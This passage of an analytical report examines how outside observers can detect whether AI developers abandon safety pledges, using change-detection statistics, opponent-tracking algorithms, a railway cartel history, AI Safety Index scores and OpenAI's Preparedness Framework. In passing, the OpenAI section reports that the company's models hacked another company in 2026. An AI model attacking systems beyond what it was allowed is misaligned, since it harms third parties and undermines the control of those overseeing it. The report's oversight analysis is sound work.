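The miss rates should also depend on what rivals have been doing. With the rates from the earlier illustration of the switching model, one cut corner by a developer would raise the chance that it has lapsed from 13.5% to 69% if its rival had been careful, but only to 17% if its rival had just cut corners. An observer who uses a single average rate will underestimate the chance of a lapse when the developer was unprovoked and overestimate it when the developer was retaliating.

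### The cumulative-sum test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test for spotting when the quality of a stream of manufactured goods had got worse. Statisticians call it CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and it needs fewer guesses than the Bayesian update. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it as a running tally. Each new observation adds a score, the tally never drops below zero, and the observer raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold:

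new tally = the larger of 0 and (old tally + score)

An observation's score is the natural logarithm of how many times as likely it is after a change as before. A missed report is six times as likely from a developer that has lapsed as from one that hasn't, so it scores ln 6, or 1.79. A published report scores ln(0.4 ÷ 0.9), or −0.81. Rounding these to +2 and −1 makes the tally easy to keep on paper. The tally for the seven releases in the example is 2, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0. An observer with a threshold of 4 would raise the alarm at the second miss.

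The tally can't fall below zero, so a developer can't build up credit that would offset later missed reports. Without this floor, a developer that had published 20 reports in a row would have a tally of −20 and could miss the next ten before the tally got back to zero.

CUSUM requires no starting probability and no guess about how often developers lapse or return, but it requires guesses for the two miss rates, which are more troublesome. It produces an alarm rather than a probability, and it detects change in only one direction, so an observer who wants to detect a return has to keep a second tally with the scores reversed.

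The review article *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) credits Gary Lorden with showing that the CUSUM test comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay in detecting a change when false alarms are very rare, and George Moustakides with showing that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. The basic result assumes that the observer knows the true error rates and that the observations are independent.

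A simulation by Xie and colleagues shows how the threshold affects both CUSUM's speed and its false alarms. They generated random numbers and, after the 500th, raised the average by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see on a chart. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 observations after it happened. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it also caused a false alarm at observation 112. They point out that a delay of 60 observations is one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second, and two months for someone who checks once a day.

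### False alarms against delay

Many observers would prefer a rule they can explain in a sentence, such as "raise the alarm after two misses in a row". The average wait for a run of *n* misses, when each release has a miss rate of *m*, is:

(1 − mⁿ) ÷ ((1 − m) × mⁿ)

The average wait for two in a row is 0.99 ÷ 0.009, or 110 releases, at a committed developer's 10% rate, and 0.64 ÷ 0.144, or about 4.4 releases, at a lapsed developer's 60% rate. Any alarm while the developer is still committed is false. If a lapsed developer stays lapsed, the average detection delay is the 4.4 releases.

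The table converts releases into months using Anthropic's pace in 2025. The company released new Claude models on six dates that year, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to Claude Opus 4.5 in November, an average of one release every two months.

| Alarm rule | Releases between false alarms | Releases from lapse to alarm | Time between false alarms | Time from lapse to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
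| One miss | 10 | 1.7 | 20 months | 3 months |
| Two misses in a row | 110 | 4.4 | 18 years | 9 months |
| Three misses in a row | 1,110 | 9.1 | 185 years | 18 months |
| CUSUM tally of 7 | 2,310 | 8.3 | 385 years | 17 months |

The one-miss rule is a simple version of a Shewhart chart, an older factory quality-control method. According to Xie and colleagues, this kind of chart has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, but it ignores everything before the latest observation. The three-miss rule also discards information, because one published report resets its count to zero. A developer that misses two reports, publishes one and then misses two more never triggers it, although the CUSUM tally goes 2, 4, 3, 5, 7. CUSUM still counts the earlier misses after a report is published, which is why it is both faster than the three-miss rule and less prone to false alarms.

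No rule can avoid the trade-off between false alarms and delay. According to Xie and colleagues, when false alarms are rare, the average delay can't be much less than the logarithm of the time between false alarms, divided by the average score per observation after the change. In this example, a lapsed developer's average score is 0.75 (using the unrounded scores), so making false alarms ten times as rare adds about three releases, or six months, to the delay. If committed developers miss 30% of reports, the average score falls to 0.19 and the same improvement adds 12 releases, or two years.

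The two-miss rule looks reasonable for one promise by one developer, but it produces more false alarms when an observer tracks many promises. If all twelve companies with frontier safety policies had releases at Anthropic's pace, tracking one promise at each would produce a false alarm about every 18 months, and tracking ten at each would produce one about every two months. A watchdog that published a false alarm every two months would soon lose its credibility. A stricter rule would make false alarms rarer, but it would also take longer to detect real lapses.

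Nine months is also long enough that the wording of a promise may well change before two misses have accumulated, since new versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have appeared about every four months on average. The delay is longer for promises that come due less often. For a report due every six months, like Anthropic's Risk Reports at their slowest, the two-miss rule would take more than two years to detect a lapse.

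### Algorithms that track a switching opponent

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem in which a program plays a repeated game against an opponent that changes strategy without warning. The program has to notice the change and find a good response. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes several such programs, including MDP-CL, DriftER and BPR+, which together cover the main approaches.

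**MDP-CL** compares two models of the opponent. It first plays random moves for a fixed number of rounds and records how the opponent responds. From these rounds it builds a Markov decision process, a table of how likely each situation is to follow each move, and calculates its best reply. While playing that reply, it builds a second model from the new rounds. After a set number of rounds, it measures the distance between the two models. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it counts this as a switch, discards both models and returns to random moves.

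**DriftER**, described in *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017), builds one model of the opponent and tracks how often it is wrong. The program predicts what will happen in each round, then marks the prediction right or wrong and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its error rate. If the top of that interval rises for several rounds in a row, the program decides that the opponent has switched and starts learning again. This is similar to the rule about misses in a row. If an opponent makes independent mistakes in at most 10% of rounds, the chance that it makes mistakes in any given three rounds in a row is at most 0.1%, so even a short run of errors is strong evidence.

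*Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) describes **BPR+**, an algorithm that stores a library of previously encountered opponent strategies and the best reply to each. It assigns each strategy a probability of being the one in use, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each round, based on the points it has just scored. It keeps every probability above zero, because Bayes' rule could never raise a probability of zero again. If no strategy in the library explains the recent scores well for several rounds, BPR+ treats the opponent's strategy as new, learns a model of it and adds that to the library.

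Of the three, only BPR+ recognises when an opponent returns to an old strategy. MDP-CL discards its old models, as Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024) note in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, and DriftER also learns afresh after each switch. In one test, BPR+ played the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that switched strategy every 100 rounds. The first time the opponent used a strategy called Bully, which always defects, BPR+ took about 60 rounds to detect and learn it. When the opponent later returned to Bully, BPR+ found the right reply in about three rounds. A variant of MDP-CL given a list of strategies from the start can also recognise a familiar one, but in a similar test it took more than 30 rounds to adjust to a switch that BPR+ detected in three.

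The worked example with the safety reports is essentially BPR+ with a library of two strategies. Observers of AI developers could extend it by listing several strategies in advance, such as the four from the race game, along with the pattern of conduct each would produce. If none of them fits the evidence, a developer may be following a rule that nobody has thought of, and it would be a mistake to classify its conduct as either "committed" or "lapsed".

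BPR+ also had a problem that applies to rivals in particular. A version that always played its best reply failed to detect when the opponent switched from Bully to tit for tat. The best reply to Bully is to defect, and tit for tat answers defection with defection, so the two strategies looked identical. The program averaged 0.99 points a round, whereas a player who knew about the switch would have averaged 2. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this "shadowing", and they raised the average to 1.67 by making the program occasionally try other moves. Similarly, a developer that has dropped a safeguard because it thinks its rival did the same may never learn that the rival would now reciprocate restraint unless it shows some restraint first. Such an experiment is far riskier with a frontier model than in a laboratory game.

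All three programs need the opponent to keep the same strategy while they learn it. Mridul and colleagues observe that an opponent that switched too often would look random. A computer game can get through a few hundred stable rounds quickly. But if each release counts as a round and a developer makes six a year, the 60 rounds that BPR+ needed to learn a new strategy would take ten years, and the three it needed to recognize a familiar one would take six months. By then the developer's policy, competitors and chief executive may have changed. An outsider also can't speed up the process by making random moves to see how the developer reacts.

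Mridul and colleagues' own program, OPS-DeMo, suits outside observers somewhat better because it uses only the opponent's actions, whereas BPR+ learns from its own scores, which a watchdog doesn't have. OPS-DeMo assumes that the opponent is following a particular strategy and keeps a running error, adding more for actions that are unlikely under that strategy. In the safety-report example, if the developer is assumed to be committed, a missed report would add 0.9 and a published one 0.1. The error also decays over time, so that ordinary slips don't add up to an alarm. The program still needs a ready-made list of possible strategies and the probability of each action under them, which for AI developers means making the same guesses as before.

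### A railway cartel that switched between cooperation and price war

Economists have inferred hidden switches from real data at least once, with some success. In the 1880s, a legal cartel of American railways called the Joint Executive Committee set the price of carrying grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. Its members sometimes charged the agreed rates, but at other times cooperation broke down and a price war followed. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, asked whether these switches could be detected from weekly prices and quantities alone.

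Rail prices could fall without a price war. The most important other cause was competition from ships on the Great Lakes, which ran only from about late April to November, when the water was free of ice. A low rail price in June might only mean that the ships were running. In Porter's model, prices and quantities therefore depended on costs, whether the lakes were open and the number of railways in the cartel. Each week also belonged to one of two hidden regimes, cooperation or price war, with higher prices under cooperation than the other factors could explain. Porter then tested whether costs and demand could account for the data without any switches between regimes, and rejected that hypothesis.

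Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, compared Porter's result with two historical records. Porter's method classed 246 of the 328 weeks from January 1880 to April 1886 as cooperative. The trade press had reported cooperation in only 203, while the 1893 Aldrich Report to the US Senate, which Porter had not used, gave 251. If the Aldrich figures are right, the press reported too few cooperative weeks in 1881 and too many in 1882. It reported 15 for 1881, compared with 26 in both Porter's estimate and the Aldrich data, and 48 for 1882, compared with 41 in Porter's estimate and 40 in the Aldrich data.

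This is encouraging, but the two measures partly share their evidence. Mariuzzo and Walsh counted a week as cooperative in the Aldrich data if the cartel's grain rate matched the rate that all the railways were meant to charge, and Porter's method had used the same grain rates. The totals could also be similar without including the same weeks. The paper's yearly Aldrich counts add up to 231, 20 fewer than its stated total, but even 231 is closer to Porter's estimate than to the press reports.

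Lee and Porter (1984) still used the press reports, but treated them as an imperfect signal of the true regime and allowed for misclassified weeks when estimating the model. They again found that cooperation had broken down at times, and that prices fell significantly when it did. Observers of AI developers could treat news reports in the same way. A story that a company has abandoned its testing is evidence, but not proof, that it has, and how much it should shift the odds depends on how often such stories turn out to be right.

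The cartel also shows that an observer could correctly detect the end of cooperation but wrongly blame one of the players for it. Ellison (1994) studied the same railways to find out what had set off the price wars, using a model in which the chance of a price war depended on whether one was already under way, much like the 5% and 10% in the safety-report example. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, Ellison found little evidence that signs of cheating by individual railways had triggered the price wars. Unexpected shocks to demand fitted better, and Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar conclusion using data on New York grain prices.

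Porter had two advantages that nobody watching AI developers has. A price war shows up directly in prices, which the trade press published every week, whereas no single public number falls when a developer stops being careful. The railways also switched between cooperation and price war several times in 328 weeks, so Porter could estimate from the data how the two regimes differed. Even for Anthropic, nobody knows for certain which of the 13 or so quarters belong to which state.

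### Where the numbers are weakest

A short record makes it hard to replace a guess about a committed developer's miss rate with a measurement. Suppose a developer has published all six reports due in a year. A developer with a 30% miss rate would still have a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of doing so, so the year's record isn't enough to choose confidently between the 10% miss rate that gave an answer of 84% and the 30% rate that gave 40%. For 13 reports in a row, the chance drops to about 1%, but observing that many would take more than two years, and the developer would have to stay in the same state throughout.

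Pooling several developers gives more observations but requires assuming that the developers are alike. It is more honest to run the calculation with a range of miss rates and publish all the results. Reporting "between 40% and 84%" is less satisfying than reporting "84%", but it makes clear that the evidence points to a possible lapse and can't yet establish one.

Dependence between observations is a more dangerous problem, because it makes weak evidence look strong. The update treats each miss as independent evidence. If the same understaffed team was responsible for both reports, the second miss may add almost no information, and the probability of a switch should be closer to 48% than 84%. Counting one miss twice, once from the log and once from a news story about it, causes a similar error, because it multiplies the odds by 36 instead of six. Some versions of CUSUM handle dependent data,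 but the user has to specify how the observations depend on one another.

Independence is worth checking separately, because a developer can have the right average but the wrong pattern. For example, a developer that misses 10% of its reports looks committed on average, but it probably isn't if the missing reports all belong to its most capable models. In *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, Ganzfried (2023) tested whether 500 people were playing rock-paper-scissors at random, using 50 plays from each. Only 36 people (7%) departed detectably from random play in how often they chose each move, but 210 (42%) did in the order of their moves. Ganzfried concludes from a stricter combined test that 61% of the players were following the random strategy, which is too strong, since finding no departure in 50 plays doesn't show that there is none.

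The last difficulty is that the developer can read about these methods too. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) criticises earlier programs, including BPR+, for assuming that opponents switch at random, when a capable opponent may predict the observer's actions and respond to them. The program it proposes models the opponent's beliefs about the observer. This requires information on how well the opponent is doing, which is easy to get in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. AI developers aren't in such a game, since both would lose from a catastrophe, and outsiders don't know how much each gains by cutting corners on safety.

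Some alarm rules are easier to evade than others. A developer that knows an observer waits for three misses in a row can skip two reports out of every three indefinitely without setting off the alarm. The same pattern sets off the CUSUM tally with a threshold of 7 at the fifth release. The developer would have to limit itself to one miss in three to avoid setting off the rounded tally.

A developer could evade any rule based on counting reports by publishing each one on time while cutting the testing behind it. The calculation would then put the chance of a lapse at about 4%, however poor the testing became, because the observer is measuring only the part of the promise that is easiest to keep. Adding a signal that is harder to fake, such as whether outside testers had access before release, would help the observer detect this kind of lapse, but the observer would have to guess another pair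 of error rates.

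## Separating a real change from noise

A missing safety report is evidence of a lapse only if the developer owed one and failed to publish it. Before including any apparent change in a calculation, an observer should check six common innocent explanations that could have produced the same record. They are innocent only in the sense that the developer hasn't switched strategy, and its conduct may still deserve criticism.

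| Innocent explanation | What the observer sees | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic edit | New text on a policy page | Compare only the sentences that state a duty, a threshold or an exception |
| Late document | No report on the due date | Wait out a grace period fixed in advance, then record "late" or "missing" |
| Model outside the policy's scope | A release with no safety assessment | Apply the scope rule in force on the release date |
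| Threshold reached for the first time | Sudden new restrictions or delays | See whether the old rule already required them at this level of capability |
| Changed measuring instrument | A score that moves | Regrade old evidence by the new method, or see whether everyone's score moved |
| Wider disclosure | Fresh bad news about a developer | Date the conduct, not the news |

### Page edits without substance

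On 5 September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' policy pages, detected that OpenAI had reformatted the page presenting its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety practices fit California's and the EU's rules. The word "Loading…" had disappeared, and a notice that the reader's browser doesn't support the video tag had appeared. ConductAtlas rated the edit low in severity and found no change to the framework's substance.

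The edit looks large if you count sentences. It changed three of the page's eight sentences and added a ninth, so software that ranks alerts by the share of text affected might have put it near the top. A written summary can also mislead. ConductAtlas said the video notice replaced a link to a safety article, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, but the side-by-side comparison shows the link still in place just after the notice. Someone who read only the summary might have suspected OpenAI of hiding the article.

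Cosmetic edits also tend to arrive in groups. On 19 August ConductAtlas logged changes to four OpenAI documents: its main safety page, two system cards and the same governance page. *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026), ConductAtlas' record for the safety page, lists among the changes that OpenAI replaced a featured link to its April 2025 Preparedness Framework with newer material. All four records concern links to other articles, at least in part, so a single refresh of the website probably set off all four alerts. An observer should count them as one event and not as evidence of a lapse, even though the removed link could look like OpenAI dropping its main safety policy.

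A page monitor can also miss an important change. OpenAI's governance page is an announcement, and the framework opens in a separate window. A monitor that checks only the announcement would flag the video notice but not a rewritten threshold in the framework, so the observer needs to save and compare the framework as well.

### Lateness, scope and first crossings

A late document can look like a missing one if the observer stops collecting evidence before it appears. The Future of Life Institute, a watchdog group, stopped collecting evidence for its winter 2025 scorecard on 8 November. A safety report published on 9 November would have counted as absent that winter and as an improvement the following summer, although it missed the cutoff by only a day. A grace period of, say, 30 days avoids this, provided the observer sets it beforehand and applies it to every developer. Repeated lateness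 is more serious, because outsiders never get to object before release if a developer's reports always come out after the models they describe.

A commitment's scope rules can permit an omission. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to assessing a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before first releasing it, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version of the same model needs another assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google DeepMind believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.0 (2025) required another assessment after any material gain in capability.

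If Google DeepMind released a much better version of an existing model without a new assessment, it could breach the September 2025 text but comply with the April 2026 one. The missing assessment would then be allowed, but the narrower rule should be logged as a revision. Outsiders can use benchmarks to check the gain in capability, but they can't check what Google DeepMind believes about its earlier reasoning.

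A developer's conduct may also change abruptly because a rule it has had for years applies for the first time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI said it did so because the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. If OpenAI's existing policy already called for stronger protections at that level of capability, the company was following an old rule, which a less capable model a year earlier would not have triggered, rather than adopting a more cautious strategy. An observer can check this by applying the old text to the new model and seeing what it required.

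### A scorecard as a time series

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies about twice a year, is the best public material for studying a change in measurement method. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute's staff organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Reviewers gave each company one grade per domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, though not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. An A is worth 4.0, a C+ 2.3 and an F 0.

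In the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, eight reviewers assessed eight companies using 35 indicators. Seven of those companies also have a score from the summer 2025 edition, which had six reviewers.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change since winter | Rank, winter to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | 1st, unchanged |
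| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | 2nd, unchanged |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | 3rd, unchanged |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 6th to 4th |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | 5th, unchanged |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | 8th to 6th |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 4th to 7th |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | 7th to 8th |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | – | 9th, new |

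OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03, from just above the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ to just below it. The institute grades the new score, 2.28, as a C in the scorecard and as a C+ in the text that discusses the results.

A change in the panel could easily produce a fall of this size. Six reviewers worked on both editions, two left after the winter and one joined. Suppose that every reviewer graded every domain, and that the six gave OpenAI an average of 2.30 both times. If the two who left had averaged 2.34 and the newcomer 2.16, the overall scores would be 2.31 and then 2.28 without anyone changing their mind. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether this happened. It could settle the question without revealing those grades by publishing the average change among the six who stayed.

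OpenAI's total has stayed steady, but some of its grades in individual domains have changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) grades it lower than before in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, and higher in current harms and existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control). Its risk assessment grade fell from B to C+, yet the institute now ranks it first in that domain.

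Six of the eight companies got a lower grade for risk assessment than in the winter. When most companies' grades fall together, the cause is probably something they share, such as a stricter panel or a weakness across the industry. The institute noted, for instance, that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models under review. These experiments measure how much a model helps people do harm.

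### Why xAI fell and Meta rose

xAI's drop from fourth to seventh is harder to dismiss. The change of reviewers can't plausibly explain it. If every reviewer graded every domain, the two who left would have had to give xAI at least 2.4 on average, while the six who stayed gave it no more than 0.76. Nor did adding Mistral push xAI down, since Mistral came last.

The ranks still exaggerate the change. In the winter, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, so small differences decided the order. Alibaba Cloud has since climbed two places even though its score fell. DeepSeek lost more points than xAI but only one place, so its fall got less attention. DeepSeek had also gained 0.65 points between the two 2025 editions before losing 0.55. It has never published a safety framework, and scores may swing widely when reviewers have little evidence.

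The two new indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, both belong to the current harms domain. xAI got an F in that domain in both editions. An F covers scores below 0.7, and each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so current harms can account for at most 0.12 of xAI's 0.52-point fall. OpenAI's grade in this domain rose, so excluding the domain makes its decline slightly larger. Its average across the other five domains fell by between 0.04 and 0.16 points. Incidents can also change scores in this domain between editions, even when the indicators stay the same. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, partly blamed incidents involving ChatGPT for the low scores that winter.

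The institute's survey of companies matters more. Five companies answered it for each edition, but xAI answered only in the winter and Meta only in the summer. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and many of its questions are about whistleblowing, which counts toward the governance grade. xAI's grade for information sharing fell from C to D, its largest drop in any domain, and its governance grade fell from D to F. Based on the grade boundaries, those two domains account for between 0.17 and 0.43 of its total fall. Meta's largest gain was also in information sharing, from D- to D+.

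Refusing a survey is a change in conduct, and xAI has become less open, but that doesn't show that it now tests its models less carefully. The reviewers had other complaints, including "gaping holes" in its testing and reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children, but its current harms grade was already as low as it could go. They also lowered its safety framework grade from a D+ in the winter to a D in the summer, although xAI was still using the same August 2025 text. They may have had good reasons, such as new doubts about whether xAI follows the framework.

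The survey explains only part of Meta's rise. In April 2026 Meta published a new framework with more detail on how it identifies risks, and the reviewers raised its framework grade from D+ to C-. But the new framework also weakened Meta's promise to stop development. Anthropic's framework grade rose too, from C+ to B-, in the same edition where the institute criticised the company for dropping its pause commitment. A domain grade can therefore rise even when a developer drops the one promise that a rival depends on.

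### Mistral's objection to the method

Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the index penalises developers that let anyone download their models' weights. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that businesses using its models decide how to deploy them and can add the safety controls they need. It also said that independently scrutinised open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

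The objection has some force. For example, one indicator is whether a developer prevents customers from training the safeguards out of a model, which is much harder once they have the weights. But Mistral also got an F for its safety framework and for governance, and a company that releases open weights can still publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy. Meta's framework covers open releases, and Mistral had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework.

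A bias of this kind distorts comparisons over time less than it distorts the rankings. If the method lowers open developers' scores by half a point in every edition, the half point cancels out when one edition is compared with the next. It stops cancelling out if a company changes how it releases its models. Meta wrote in July 2025 that it would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. If it shifts towards closed models, its score could rise without any improvement in its testing.

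The same reasoning applies to the institute's own views. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A consistently severe panel can still detect a change, but if the panel becomes more severe between editions, scores could fall even when developers' commitments haven't changed. This is another reason to publish returning reviewers' scores separately.

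### Four weakened pause pledges

In July 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. This was its most serious finding, and it doesn't depend on the scores. Reviewers thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Their agreement adds little independent confirmation, because the staff who prepared the evidence had already drawn attention to the changed wording, but such confirmation isn't necessary when anyone can compare the documents.

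Google DeepMind's wording weakened in stages. In version 1.0 (May 2024), the company wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development". In version 2.0 (February 2025), it wrote that a response plan "may involve" a hold until adequate safeguards were available. The section on response plans in version 3.0 (September 2025) and its equivalent in version 3.1 contain no such sentence.

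"Voided" is a fair description of what happened to the explicit promise to pause development, but it is too strong for decisions about release. Google DeepMind still says it will release a model that has crossed a dangerous threshold only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. When judging a model open to misuse, it may take into account that similar models with few safeguards are already available. It doesn't require deployment safeguards for further development. Security measures do apply during development, but the company can decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches that of comparable models.

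An outside analysis, Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concluded that the latest version improved the framework overall. It praised a stricter security standard and a new set of lower thresholds for less extreme harm, but found the governance section thin. This doesn't contradict the institute, because Frontier Risk was judging the April 2026 update, and the pause wording was gone before then.

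Meta made its change in one step. According to the institute, Meta's older framework had the instruction "Stop" for a model at the critical threshold and "Do not release" for one at the high threshold. In the framework of 7 April 2026, these became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Meta thus replaced instructions for what to do if safeguards weren't good enough with weaker ones based on the assumption that they are. It also broadened the framework by adding loss of human control to the risks covered.

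In both cases the evidence concerns wording. The institute didn't report that either company had crossed a threshold and continued when the old text would have required it to stop. Both companies published their new versions, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists all four versions with their dates. The finding for both is therefore "openly revised", and it is not yet known whether their conduct has changed.

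The changes described in the July report were spread over more than a year, though the report could give the impression that four developers had given up their pledges at about the same time. Google DeepMind first softened its wording in February 2025 and had removed it by September, and the clause that the institute criticised in OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. Only Anthropic's change, on 24 February 2026, and Meta's, in April, came between the cut-off dates of the winter and summer editions, and GovAI had already analysed Anthropic's. An observer who dated all four changes to July 2026 might also conclude that the other developers had followed Anthropic, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made their changes months earlier.

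### Hundreds of chances to be wrong

An observer who checks enough things will probably find something that appears to have changed. A watchdog that tracked all 37 indicators for all nine companies would have 333 pairs to test. If each test had a 5% false-positive rate, the watchdog would get about 17 false alarms (333 × 0.05) even if nothing had changed. Leaving out Mistral and the two new indicators, which have no earlier values, would still leave 280 pairs and about 14 false alarms. Publishing only those alarms would make it look as if the companies had broken many promises.

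Most alarms can be false even when some pairs have really changed. Suppose ten of the 333 pairs have changed and the tests catch eight of them. The other 323 pairs produce about 16 false alarms, so about two-thirds of all the alarms are false, and the watchdog can't tell which.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter by dividing the 5% error rate by the number of tests. For 333 tests, that gives an error rate of 0.015% per test and keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. With evidence this limited, the correction would also miss most of the real changes.

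A watchdog can limit false alarms by choosing its comparisons beforehand. If it cares about pause pledges, it could name four developers' pledges in advance and test only those. With a 5% error rate for each test, it would expect an average of one false alarm every five rounds. It can still look through the other indicators, but it needs new evidence before announcing a change it finds there.

Repeating the test also helps. If the watchdog in the example counts only pairs that raise an alarm in two editions in a row, its false alarms fall from 16 to about one (323 × 0.05 × 0.05), and it still catches about six of the ten real changes. This works only if the errors in the two editions are unrelated. A newly strict reviewer who stays on the panel would repeat the same false alarm, and would probably cause several at once.

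### A standard of evidence

An observer can show that a developer has revised a promise by comparing two dated versions of a document and ruling out a cosmetic edit, without any statistics. It is harder to show that a developer has changed its strategy. Before claiming that, an observer should have independent signals, evidence that the change has lasted, an action that required the developer to give something up, and a prediction stated in advance.

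Signals are independent if they could be wrong for different reasons. xAI's missing survey and its lower grade for information sharing aren't independent, because the missing survey helped lower the grade. A missing survey and an outside tester's report that it had access for less time would be independent.

A change is persistent if it outlasts the event that might have caused it. For system cards, the observer could require the same omission in two consecutive major releases. For the index, the observer would need two editions, which takes about a year. xAI has so far missed one survey. Google DeepMind's pause wording has been absent from two consecutive versions, so its removal was not a drafting slip that the company later corrected.

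An action with a real downside for the developer, such as releasing a model without a legally required report and risking a fine and a public dispute, could support a claim that the developer has lapsed. Delaying a valuable product could support a claim that it has become more careful. OpenAI's two-week pause in August had a real downside for the company, although the public knows of it mainly from OpenAI. None of the index's evidence on xAI clearly qualifies, since ignoring a voluntary survey has almost no downside.

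Observers should make the prediction in advance because they can make almost any new score fit a story afterwards. For xAI, an observer could write down two forecasts before the next edition. The first is that if the missing survey explains most of the fall, xAI's grades for governance and information sharing will recover once it answers again. The second is that if its safety work has got worse, those grades will stay low even with a completed survey, and its next flagship model will again come out without tests of its ability to do AI research. The observer should date both forecasts and say how large a recovery would count. If xAI doesn't answer the next survey either, the observer can't use the grades to tell which explanation is right and will have to rely on what xAI publishes about testing its next model.

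## A worked case: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version on 15 April 2025. In the second half of 2026, its models hacked another company, and OpenAI paused some of its training twice and released the first model it had placed in its highest danger category. It had promised to halt development at that level, so these months are a good test of how well outsiders can judge such a promise.

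OpenAI may have kept its old commitment, in which case its conduct should match the old text even when that was inconvenient. It may have abandoned the commitment once it became burdensome, in which case its conduct should fall short specifically when compliance would delay a valuable model. Or it may have replaced the commitment with a stricter one, in which case it should do things the old text never required and eventually write the new rule down.

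### April 2025: what OpenAI removed and added

The most criticised change was the removal of persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people at scale, and said it would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage). OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of risks that it studies but doesn't routinely test for, and gave lower priority to safety drills.

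In a less visible change, OpenAI stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given some extra training). Under version 2, if the original model was below the High threshold, a fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think it has become much more capable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to the change, saying OpenAI was "quietly reducing" its commitments, though he was glad overall that the company had updated the document.

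OpenAI also added requirements. It made AI self-improvement a separate category and introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe how a model could cause severe harm and how well the protections work. For models with High cyber capability, it added a list of protections against the model itself misbehaving when staff use it widely inside the company.

The change was smaller than Goldman and Kahn's report makes it sound. They wrote that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and would now release "high risk" models with suitable protections. According to the change log, OpenAI had previously judged its safeguards by retesting the model with them in place, so a dangerous model could get a lower score. Version 2 assesses the model's abilities and its safeguards separately.

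For a model at the Critical threshold, OpenAI's instruction was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Under this wording, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified these measures, even if they aren't yet in place, although a separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI promised to publish information about a model's safeguards around major releases, but not during development, when a halt would happen. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but can't block the decision, though the board can reverse it.

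### What a careless rival would allow

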